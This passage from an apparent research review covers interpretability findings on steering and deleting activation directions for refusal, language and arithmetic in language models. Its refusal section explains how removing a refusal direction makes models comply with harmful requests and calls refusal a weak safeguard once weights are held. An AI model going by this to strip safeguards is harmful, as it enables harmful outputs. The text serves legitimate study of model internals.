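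Suppose a model refuses when the dot product w·h of a fixed vector w and the activation h is high enough. Adding c times a unit vector u to h changes this score by c(w·u), while removing h's component along u lowers it by (w·u)(u·h). Adding enough of any direction even slightly aligned with w will therefore cause refusal, but removing a direction only prevents refusal if h already has a large component along it. So causing refusal by adding a direction is weaker evidence that the model normally uses that direction than preventing refusal by removing it.

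In real models, the boundary between refusing and complying need not be flat. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes refusal and compliance as two basins, regions in which activations tend to stay. Pushing the activation into the refusal basin at only the first token of a reply to a harmless request made the model refuse, and the activations at later tokens mostly stayed on the refusal side. Pushes in many different directions could carry an activation across the same boundary.

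### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, for example when a question is incomplete or asks about something they can't know. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of request in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests, and "humanizing" requests that treat the model as a person.

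The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Gemma, the refusal directions for different categories typically had similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. The similarity was 0.92 for hate speech and help with crimes, but only 0.13 for general safety and incomplete requests. Sampling error can't explain the differences, because directions computed from fresh samples of the same category had similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99.

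Adding these directions nevertheless had very similar effects. On a test set where unedited Gemma refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, every direction raised both rates above 90%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control knob. But rates that high leave little room for differences to appear, so their results from adding the directions less strongly are more convincing. The direction for crimes brought Gemma to 98% refusal on harmful prompts and 66% on harmless ones. The direction for humanizing requests had to be added more strongly but produced nearly the same rates, 100% and 66%. The other models showed some exceptions. For example, the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen-7B's refusal rates practically unchanged, at 50% and 47%.

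The directions differed more in the reasons given for refusing. When Gemma was pushed along the humanizing direction, all its refusals cited its limits as an AI. Along the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of its refusals cited an unclear request, and along the direction for crimes, 88% cited safety or ethics. The pattern was less consistent in the other models. Safety was the most common reason in Llama's refusals even along the humanizing direction.

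Removing the directions gave much less uniform results. Joad and colleagues removed each category's direction and tested the model on refusals from all 11 categories. In Gemma, removing any one of ten of the 11 directions reversed at most 4% of refusals. The range was 14% to about 40% in Llama, and under 1% to well over half in Qwen-7B. This fits the formula above, where adding a direction and removing it have different effects. Adding a large amount of a direction can cause refusal if it is aligned well enough with the decision, even if removing it takes away little of what normally causes refusal.

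Joad and colleagues also report that a mixed direction, built from all 11 categories, reversed between 70% and 87% of refusals, depending on the model, and they take this as evidence of a shared core. But those figures match their appendix's figures for directions built in other ways, and the mixed direction averaged only 35 to 46% across repeated samples. They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many separate features, to rank the features most associated with each kind of refusal. They report that about 880 of the top 1,000 features are common to all 11 categories, which can't be right, because some pairs of categories share fewer than 800. Every pair still shares more than 700, which suggests a large overlap.

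A separate test in Gemma suggests that the overlap is mostly limited to refusals about safety and content policy. Removing one direction derived from safety refusals left refusal rates of 0 to 15% in the seven categories of this kind. In the four categories concerned with the model's limits or unclear requests, 34 to 45% of refusals remained.

Some of the apparent variety may come from differences in the prompts' topics and wording. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tried to avoid this with 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set contained a question the model could not know the answer to, a similar one it should decline for safety or privacy reasons, and an answerable version of each. In three models and a retrained version of each, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to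 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. The part the two directions share, which is each one's component along the midpoint between them, accounts for 85 to 90% of each direction's squared length.

A classifier that Son and colleagues trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They propose that earlier layers determine whether a model refuses and later layers determine why. That would explain why Joad and colleagues could produce similar refusal rates with different stated reasons.

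In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) found a similar overlap between three reasons for declining: ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B and used pairs of prompts that differed in one detail, such as a question about the release date of *Casino Royale* with and without the film's year. Adding the direction for one reason also changed how often the model declined for the others, while random directions had no effect. Directions from these matched pairs worked better than directions from unrelated datasets, which supports the suspicion that differences between datasets make refusal directions look more distinct than they are.

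### How many dimensions are enough?

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) address this dispute in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* by measuring steering dimensionality, which they define as the smallest number of directions needed to control a behavior reliably. They add or remove subspaces of increasing dimension and record how often the model changes its behavior in the intended way while still writing coherently. Without the coherence requirement, a model that produced gibberish would count as having stopped refusing.

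A behavior has dimension t if the results meet two conditions. Up to t dimensions, each extra direction should make both adding and removing at least as effective as before (monotonicity). Beyond t, further directions should make little difference (saturation). If a behavior is one-dimensional in this sense, one direction is enough to control it, but many different directions may each work.

The study tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions. For each kind of refusal, it used 200 contrasting examples to find the subspaces in three ways: by clustering the activation differences, by ordinary PCA, and by PCA without subtracting the average first. It tested each condition on 50 prompts, with three answers per prompt.

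Refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional in both models. In Qwen, all three methods found directions that controlled it well. In Llama, only ordinary PCA failed to, probably because subtracting the average removes the shift that harmful requests have in common. This is compatible with the gain that Wollschläger and colleagues got from combining directions. They needed four independent directions to beat the difference-in-means direction, which suggests that the difference in means already combines much of what the separate directions contain.

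Wang and colleagues also studied refusal on instruction, where the prompt tells the model to decline every request, including harmless ones. Removing even five dimensions did not stop Llama from refusing. In Qwen, it changed the refusals but also made many answers incoherent. The researchers conclude that this kind of refusal has a much richer geometry.

That conclusion may be too strong, because they looked for the two kinds of refusal in different ways. For harmful requests, they compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts, before the model had answered. For instructed refusal, they compared finished refusals with finished answers to the same questions. The resulting directions may describe what a refusal looks like once written, rather than what makes a model obey an instruction to refuse. Comparing the same question with and without the instruction would be a fairer test. The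 experiment shows that five directions found in this way fail in two fairly small models, but five others might still work.

### Models that reason before answering

The 13 models from 2024 start their answer immediately, so whether they refuse has to be determined before the first word. Reasoning models write a chain of thought first, and whether they refuse could be determined at any point in it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) studied four open reasoning models on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, generating five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed much more often than answers from different chains, so whether a model refused was not always determined before it began to reason.

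On prompts where the chain of thought changed whether the model refused, models also differed in when the outcome was settled. In a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome, while in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B it became clear more gradually.

Removing a refusal direction increased harmful compliance in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5 to 30% of their original value, whereas the 2024 experiments found almost no loss on most benchmarks. This may be because refusal shares more directions with general reasoning in these models, or because averaging gives a worse estimate of the refusal direction when the model can decide whether to refuse at many different points.

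### The gate and what lies behind it

Because refusal is a disposition, removing it leaves a model's abilities in place, including the ability to refuse. Wang and colleagues removed the subspace for safety refusals and then instructed the models to decline every request. The models had lost much of their tendency to refuse harmful requests unprompted, but they mostly still declined when told to. This comparison uses only the directions found from harmful and harmless prompts, so it avoids the problem with the instructed-refusal directions.

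We can think of refusal as controlling whether a model uses its abilities. Changing one component of the activations can often turn refusal on or off, which makes it a weak safeguard once other people hold the weights. But we can't infer from this how many directions the abilities themselves need.

Adding the refusal direction can also make a model appear to have lost an ability. With the direction added, Gemma 7B would probably refuse the questions on a yoga exam and score close to zero, although the information needed to answer them would still be stored in the model.

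The evidence that a few directions control refusal also covers only part of what happens when a model refuses. The model first has to recognise that a request is harmful, which may depend on subtle differences in wording and context. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite work showing that models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately. If so, a model without its refusal direction may still recognise that a request is harmful but answer it.

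## Does deleting the language directions delete the language?

A model may represent a text's language, like its harmfulness, without acting on it. Language is a good test case because researchers know which language each text is in and can train a probe to check whether it is still detectable in the activations. So far, weakening or deleting a few language directions can change the language a model answers in, but the question's language is still detectable in the activations, and the model can still solve problems written in it.

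Understanding French is a capability, while replying in French is a disposition. Most of the experiments target the concept of language, and their effects on the capability are easy to confuse with their effects on the disposition.

### Early attempts

Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, looked for language directions in multilingual BERT, an early model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages to fill in missing words. They used iterative nullspace projection, which means training a linear classifier to predict the language, removing the directions it uses, and repeating with a new classifier on what remains. They ran 20 rounds on text in 15 languages.

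Afterwards, the model's vectors were much less organised by language. When the researchers grouped last-layer vectors by similarity, a score for how well the groups matched the languages fell from 80.5% to 11.4%. Among the model's 50 most likely predictions for words in English sentences, the share of English words fell from 76.7% to 32.5%. In the published examples, many of the new words were translations. For "mother", the top ten now included Russian, Polish and Greek words for mother. The most likely word was still English 87% of the time, down from 92%.

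Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, found a language subspace without training any classifiers. They averaged the vectors of 10,000 sentences in each language, set aside what the averages had in common, and removed the directions along which they differed. They removed one fewer direction than there were languages.

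Deleting the language component improved performance on tasks that depend on meaning. Multilingual BERT's accuracy at matching sentences in 36 languages with their English translations rose from 37.5% to 44.6%. On a harder task, finding answers to questions in a pool of texts in 11 languages, a version of the model improved from 23.4 to 45.9 out of 100. The gain came from matching across languages. When the pool held only one correct answer, the average score rose from 5.9 to 23.8 if the question and answer were in different languages, but fell from 84.6 to 81.6 if they were in the same one. The language component had made texts in the same language look alike regardless of their meaning, though some grouping by language remained after the deletion.

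### How many directions does a concept need?

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that removing at most k − 1 directions is enough to hide a concept with k values from linear classifiers. A two-valued concept therefore requires removing only one.

The number of language directions is limited because they come from each language's average activation. The averages for k languages differ along at most k − 1 directions, however many dimensions the activations have, just as three points always lie in a plane. Projecting out all of these directions makes the average activation the same for every language.

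Equal averages suffice because a linear classifier gives each language a score w·h + b, where h is the activation. Because the score is linear, the average score over all French texts equals the score of the average French activation. If every language has the same average activation, French and German texts get the same scores on average.

The remaining variation in scores between individual texts doesn't help. The penalties used to train such classifiers are convex, so the penalty for an average score is never greater than the average of the individual penalties. Replacing every activation with the common average therefore can't increase the classifier's expected penalty. But if all activations are identical, the classifier must give every text the same answer, so no linear classifier can beat one that ignores the activations. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear classifier can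 beat one that ignores the activations.

One limit of the guarantee is that it applies to the training penalty, not to accuracy. Suppose French texts have the values −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and German texts have 1, 1 and −2. Both average zero, yet a rule that labels negative values French is right in four cases out of six. Logistic regression, a common type of probe, would not learn this rule, because the penalty for the two large errors would outweigh the gain from the four correct labels. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that measures based on ranking can detect differences between groups with equal averages.

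The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. If French texts have the values −1 and 1 and German texts have −2 and 2, both averages are 0, but a classifier that uses absolute values can separate the languages perfectly. The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so they might separate the languages in a similar way.

The theorem also shows that nullspace projection can remove far more dimensions than necessary. When Belrose and colleagues applied it to 18 parts of speech in BERT, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than always choosing the most common part of speech. Their own method, LEACE, removed 17. At the same rate of one dimension per class per round, Gonen and colleagues' 20 rounds on 15 languages may have removed up to 300 of multilingual BERT's 768 dimensions, so the Gonen result is weak evidence that language occupies only a few dimensions.

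Two deletion methods can meet the same guarantee but do very different amounts of damage. LEACE accounts for correlations between directions to change the activations as little as possible. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. A plain projection raised the loss to 3.24, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. A large drop in performance after a plain projection may therefore overstate how much the model depends on the concept.

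### Testing whether the language is gone

With eleven languages, the theorem's limit is ten directions. Punglia and colleagues built two subspaces of that size in each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection, with machine translations into ten other languages. One subspace came from the average activation for each language, following Xie and colleagues. The other came from applying PCA to how the activations for each problem's translations differed from their average. They tested both on MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professionals translated into the same languages.

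They first measured how much of the difference between two translations of a problem lay inside each subspace. At the layer where the average-based subspace captured least, it captured 24 to 45% of the squared length of the difference on MGSM, depending on the model. The other subspace captured 30 to 46%. More than half of the difference therefore lay outside each subspace, although some of it may reflect wording or sentence length rather than language. On MATH problems not used for fitting, the average-based subspace captured about 42 to 59%, which suggests that its directions partly reflect the collection they came from.

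To test whether the language was still readable, Punglia and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the language from the activations. A frozen probe is trained on unedited activations and tested on edited ones. A retrained probe is trained on edited activations too. They trained each probe on 200 problems and tested it on the other 50, so no test problem appeared in the training data in any language. Without an edit, the probes were always right. The table gives the frozen probe's accuracy, in per cent, after ten directions of each kind were deleted. Guessing would score about 9%.

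| Model | Language averages | Translation differences | Highest variance, no language labels | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 44.1 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 100.0 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6 | 92.5 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7 | 49.4 | 29.1 | 100.0 |

The retrained probe scored 100.0% in all of these cases. Its accuracy stayed above 99.7% at every layer, rank and strength tested, including when 100 directions were deleted.

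A frozen probe's failure shows that the edit disrupted that probe, not that the language information is gone. In three models, the frozen probe could no longer recover most of this information because its weights depended on the deleted components and were not retrained to use others that still revealed the language. In the same models, deleting high-variance directions chosen without language labels did about as much damage.

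Like a frozen probe, a model's later layers keep the same weights after the edit, so they may still depend on the deleted components even if the same information survives elsewhere. This is one way a deletion can stop a behavior without removing the information behind it.

### Why the theorem still holds

A retrained probe can still score 100% after ten directions are deleted, even though, by the theorem, deleting ten is enough for eleven languages. This is mainly because the directions came from MATH and the probes were tested on MGSM. Deleting the ten average-based directions makes the language averages equal on MATH, but they can still differ on MGSM, which has easier problems and different translators.

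Even a small remaining difference can be enough for a probe to identify the language. Suppose the French and German averages differ by 10 along the first coordinate on both MATH and MGSM. Along the second coordinate, they are equal on MATH but differ by 0.5 on MGSM. Deleting the first coordinate leaves the gap of 0.5 on MGSM. If each language's activations along the second coordinate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold halfway between the averages identifies the language correctly 99.4% of the time. A real probe can also combine thousands of coordinates.

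The guarantee also doesn't apply to most of the edits Punglia and colleagues tested. Removing fewer than ten of the average-based directions generally leaves some averages different. The subspace built from translation differences contains the directions along which translations vary most, but it may not include every direction along which the averages differ. A partial deletion leaves a smaller component that a retrained probe can still detect.

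The results show that ten directions fitted on one collection can fail to remove language from another, but not that language needs more than ten directions within a single collection. A direct test of that would be to fit the ten directions on some MGSM problems and probe the rest, though averages from a few hundred problems would still be imprecise. The failure across collections matters more in practice, because a developer can't fit a deletion to every text a model will encounter.

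### Correct answers in the wrong language

Punglia and colleagues were testing an idea from *When Less Language is More* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that language-specific components interfere with reasoning. Zhao and colleagues weakened these components in a model's middle layers and strengthened them in the upper layers to keep the answer in the right language. Average accuracy on MGSM rose in all ten models they tested, by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. It also rose on tests of common sense and academic knowledge.

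They also measured the share of answers that were in the language of the question. On MGSM, this share rose or hardly changed in every model. They reported that stronger removal pushed answers into English, and discussed the trade-off.

However, accuracy and language were averaged separately, so the averages don't show how many answers were both correct and in the right language. With the edit, Qwen2.5-7B answered 70.8% of the problems correctly and used the right language 84.4% of the time. The share of answers that did both could be anywhere from 55.2% to 70.8%.

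Punglia and colleagues measured this share directly and called it joint accuracy. They tried 37 versions of the edit on Qwen2.5-7B. The standard version weakened the language component by 30% in ten middle layers and strengthened it by 30% in the last eight, so these experiments changed the component without deleting it. The table shows percentages for the unedited model and for the versions with the highest accuracy and the highest joint accuracy.

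| Edit | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Ten directions, half dose | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| One direction, standard dose | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

The edit with ten directions produced more correct answers, but about 12% of all its answers were correct but in the wrong language, compared with 0.2% for the unedited model. Its joint accuracy, which counts only correct answers in the right language, fell by 8.8 points. Only three of the 37 versions improved joint accuracy. One of them, the edit with one direction, gained 1.6 points, but Punglia and colleagues chose it using the same problems on which they scored it, and they say the gain needs confirmation on new problems.

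Part of the accuracy gain may come from shorter answers. Punglia and colleagues stopped each answer after 512 tokens, and without an edit, 79% of Telugu answers and 37% of Bengali answers reached that limit. English usually takes far fewer tokens than Telugu to say the same thing, so an answer that drifts into English is more likely to finish.

Punglia and colleagues also tried to produce the same pattern without editing any activations. The MGSM prompts contained eight worked examples, followed by a question and a cue to answer. The researchers left the question in its original language but switched the examples and the cue to English or Chinese. With English, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 1.8 points, but its joint accuracy fell by 40.5 points. With Chinese, accuracy rose by 3.4 points and joint accuracy fell by 58.2 points. Joint accuracy fell in the other three models too.

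So moving a model into a language it handles better can produce gains about as large as many of those Zhao and colleagues reported. This doesn't prove that their gains arose the same way, and Punglia and colleagues say the differences between the two protocols rule out that conclusion. In Qwen3-8B, for example, Zhao and colleagues' edit raised accuracy by 1.3 points while the share of answers in the right language stayed at 27%.

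A more serious concern is that Zhao and colleagues chose the strength of the edit by searching a grid of settings for the best results, apparently on the test problems themselves. Punglia and colleagues found that the released code picks the best setting separately for each language, though they couldn't confirm that this code produced the published numbers. Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 0.9 points is two or three problems out of 250 per language, so choosing among many settings could account for much of it.

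The drift into another language is also easy to reverse, at least when a prompt causes it. In GLM-Z1-9B, switching the examples to English reduced joint accuracy to about 15%. Adding a request to answer in the language of the question raised it to about 72% in each of two runs, compared with 70.4% and 73.8% for the original prompts. The model could still write in the languages of the questions, and the English examples had only made it less likely to do so.

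### Deleting one language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to remove a single language by finding features active mainly in that language. Projecting out the top two feature directions for a language raised the model's prediction loss much more on text in that language than on text in others. But in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second French direction was also one of the top two for Spanish, and deleting the French pair increased the loss on Spanish as well.

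In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, usually with fewer than five such features per language. The exception was English, where deleting the features barely changed the loss in most layers, perhaps because the model represents English together with general concepts.

These results come closest to deleting a language, but an edit can raise the loss without removing any of the language. Suppose an edit moves half of the probability on French words to English words and leaves the proportions among the French words unchanged. The loss on French text then rises by one bit per token, although the model can still predict which French word comes next as well as before, given that the next word is French.

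Tests of what the model can do have given less clear results. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that suppressing language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B changed how well the model predicted text but did not reliably affect its accuracy on XWinograd, a test of common sense in several languages. Suppressing them in every layer could disrupt several languages at once. A clearer test would be to ask the edited model questions about French passages and accept answers in English. If it still answered correctly, the edit would have changed its tendency to write French without removing its ability to understand the language.

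## How many directions does arithmetic need?

An ability is easier to tell from a tendency in arithmetic, because a model that answers 52 to 27 + 35 is wrong whatever language it answers in. Recent studies have located the numbers in simple sums along 9 to 32 directions. None of them shows that deleting those directions from a large model removes arithmetic and spares other skills. The edit that best separates arithmetic from reasoning deletes millions of small components of the weights.

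### The number helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98.0% of the 10,000 possible problems right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. Each number is a single token in all three models, so at any layer one activation has to represent the entire number.

Part of that activation changes roughly in proportion to the number. Other parts repeat at regular intervals. A part with a period of 10, for example, has the same value for 7, 17 and 27, so it depends only on the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark found clear periods of 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J. They added a period of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because our number system is decimal. They then modelled the activation for a number a as

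h(a) ≈ C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where C is a matrix whose nine columns are directions in the residual stream. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and counting upwards moves it once around the circle per period. The linear term stretches the circles into a coil, which is why the researchers call the whole shape a generalised helix. Nine dimensions is a slight overcount, because sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number.

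On this account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles, a method called the Clock algorithm. The table shows the steps for 27 + 35, with each position on a circle given as a fraction of a full turn.

| | Linear term | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 27 | 0.27 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 35 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Sum, without whole turns | 62 | 0.62 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

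A position of 0.2 on the circle with period 10 means the answer ends in 2, and a position of 0.0 on the circle with period 2 means it is even. The numbers 62 and 162 have the same position on all four circles, so only the linear term distinguishes them.

Adding the two activations together would not produce these rotations. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and 35 is at (−1, 0). Their sum, (−1.31, −0.95), points to 0.6 of a turn, halfway between the two, which would make the last digit 6. Adding angles requires multiplication, as in the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Here it gives (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31, the cosine of 0.2 of a turn. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J does something similar, but they could only locate the step roughly and couldn't isolate it. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token,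 the feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer.

In principle, a model could add using a single direction, with each number's position along it proportional to its value, but small errors would make the answers unreliable. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a line closely fitted GPT-J's representations of numbers (R² = 0.997). Yet adding numbers by their positions on it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

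### What deleting the helix does

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark took a sum such as 14 + 35 and replaced the activation for 14 with the helix's approximation of the activation for 27. They measured how much this raised the model's score for 62, the sum of 27 and 35. At the best layer, the helix raised the score for the new answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation for 27 and 6.13 for the top nine principal components. A helix fitted to the same numbers in random order did not have this effect.

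They also deleted the nine helix dimensions from the first number's activation in GPT-J, which harmed addition about as much as removing that layer's entire activation at the same position. Belrose and colleagues proved that hiding a property with 100 values from linear classifiers can take up to 99 directions, so nine is a small number to cause this much damage.

But this deletion hides one of the two numbers from the model, and addition requires both. It is closer to deleting a concept than a capability, and it would probably harm any other task that depends on the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't measure the effect on unrelated skills, or check whether a retrained probe could still read the number.

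The helix also explains some tasks better than others. It reproduced 95% of the real activation's effect on subtracting 23, but only 66% on multiplying by 1.5. The top nine principal components did better on that multiplication (85%), on dividing by 5 and rounding down, and on solving x − a = 0. The models must therefore also use information about numbers that the helix's nine functions leave out. Even for addition, the helix for the sum explained Llama's activations less well than those of the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may also use other methods.

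Deleting a subspace seems to have a more selective effect when it represents a narrower quantity, such as the number of characters written since the last line break. A model has to track this count to break lines at a fixed width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that deleting the count's subspace at one early layer had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. Changing the count within six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke lines.

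*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports that deleting compact subspaces lowered accuracy by more than 90 percentage points in small models trained on modular arithmetic, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. These models have few other skills to damage, so testing them can't establish whether deleting arithmetic from a general-purpose model would leave its other skills intact.

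### A shared module for addition

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons to add numbers and to work out dates and times. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around a circle of twelve months.

The researchers located the sum with distributed alignment search, which trains a small subspace so that swapping in another prompt's component makes the model answer as if it had that prompt's value. They used 16 directions for addition and hours, and 8 for months and weekdays. These were the largest sizes they tried, so larger subspaces might have worked better. When they copied the result of a sum such as 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered February about as reliably as it normally answers such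 questions. Copying from a months question into a sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60% of cases.

Much of this calculation takes place in 28 neurons in the feed-forward part of layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. They form groups, each handling one period between 2 and 100. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent when it is intact, when these 28 neurons are set to zero, and when all the other feed-forward neurons in the layer are set to zero. For the calendar and clock tasks, it covers only questions that look ahead by at most one cycle.

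| Task | Intact | 28 neurons zeroed | Only the 28 kept | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |

With the neurons zeroed, the model kept about a quarter of its margin over guessing on addition and about half on hours. So the model relies heavily on these neurons but can still get some answers without them. Reversing the sign of their activations, which supplies wrong information instead of none, cut accuracy on addition to 3.0%.

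Zeroing neurons also removes less than projecting out the directions they write to, because other neurons can still write to those directions. Projecting out all the directions that these 28 neurons write to might therefore do more damage, both to addition and to other skills. Feucht and colleagues tested only arithmetic, dates and times, but their results already show that addition would be hard to remove without also harming a model's ability to work with dates.

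### Do other models use the same directions?

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, applied the same search to Google's Gemma-4-12B. They gave it additions and subtractions with answers up to 99, either as text or as images. At layer 43 of 48, they swapped the components of two problems along 22 directions, out of 3,840, and the model wrote the other problem's full answer in 69 to 86% of cases. They compared sets of 16, 22 and 32 directions, and 22 was the smallest that kept at least 90% of the 32-direction result for every type of problem.

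Control was much weaker in Ministral-3-14B, where swapping 32 directions worked in only 30 to 40% of cases. Doubling to 64 directions raised success on typed additions from 31% to 34%. Since the extra directions helped so little, the model probably also gets the answer in another way, for example from other token positions.

Gemma uses 22 directions partly because it writes numbers one digit at a time. Telling ten digits apart by their averages takes nine directions, just as telling eleven languages apart takes ten. When Juan and colleagues removed these nine digit directions from the subspace, the swap succeeded less than 1% of the time for every type of problem. When they removed nine random directions instead, it succeeded 34 to 79% of the time. The other 13 directions are unrelated to the current digit and hold information about the next one. When the researchers took those 13 components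 from a problem whose answer was 57 and the nine digit components from one whose answer was 52, the model wrote a 7 after the 5 in 78% of cases.

These swaps show that a few directions carry the answer late in the model, after it has done the calculation, so deleting them might not remove the ability to calculate. A deletion fitted to typed problems also might not work on the same problems in images. When Juan and colleagues took a subspace fitted to one format and used it on the other, for the same operation, it had 53% of the effect of a subspace fitted to the second format. Rotating and rescaling the changes to match the second format raised this to 91%.

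The periodic directions also mattered much less in Gemma than in Llama-3.1-8B. Juan and colleagues ranked the directions in each model's subspace by how closely they matched the periodic patterns. The top 11 recovered 84% of the whole subspace's effect in Llama but only 23% in Gemma. Gemma's other 11 directions recovered just 7%, so most of the effect required both sets together. Setting the periodic components directly made the intended number the top prediction 52% of the time in Llama, but only about 5% of the time in Gemma, close to chance. One possible reason is that Llama can write these answers as single tokens, while Gemma has to prepare each digit separately.

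So a periodic pattern in the activations is weak evidence that a model calculates with it. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) similarly finds that models with similar number representations can differ fundamentally in their functional structure. The patterns are widespread and include more periods than the helix's four. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds that the models it compares share the same 63 strongest periodic components in their vectors for number tokens, though a few of these hold much of the total strength.

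Harder tasks may need more directions. Juan and colleagues excluded multiplication from their main experiments because control over it was weaker, more spread out and different from layer to layer. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studied comparisons between quantities with units, such as lengths in metres and kilometres. It used subspaces with 1,024 dimensions in its main experiments and between 256 and 2,048 in a further test. The researchers chose these sizes in advance, so a much smaller subspace might also work.

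### Sorting weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a model to stop it from reciting its training data, and found that the edit also damaged its arithmetic (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*). They worked mainly with OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public, so they could check which passages it had memorised.

The method ranks parts of the weights by loss curvature. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. If moving the weights a distance x raises the loss by 10x² in one direction and by 0.1x² in another, the first direction has 100 times the curvature.

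For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high in the directions the model uses to recite it. But these directions differ from passage to passage, so averaging over many texts makes them look flat. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 on one passage and zero on 999 others has an average of 0.1, lower than that of a direction with a curvature of only 1 on every passage. Ranking by average curvature therefore puts widely used directions at the top and specialised ones at the bottom.

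Calculating the exact curvature for billions of weights is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded two things for each weight matrix W: its inputs, and the gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in its outputs. They then found the principal directions vⱼ of the inputs and uᵢ of the gradients, without subtracting the averages first, and rewrote the matrix as a sum of simple components:

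W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

Each component takes the part of the input along vⱼ and writes it to the output along uᵢ. Its estimated curvature is the average squared size of the gradients along uᵢ times the average squared size of the inputs along vⱼ. The researchers kept the components with the highest estimated curvature, enough to account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25.

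Each of these matrices connects 4,096 inputs to 11,008 outputs, so it has about 45 million components. The edit deletes the components with the lowest curvature, which together hold about 40% of the total. They must make up at least 40% of the components, or about 18 million per matrix, and probably far more. The edited matrices still have full rank. Unlike projecting out a direction, the edit leaves every output direction available and removes many of the weak connections that lead to it.

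### What the edit damaged

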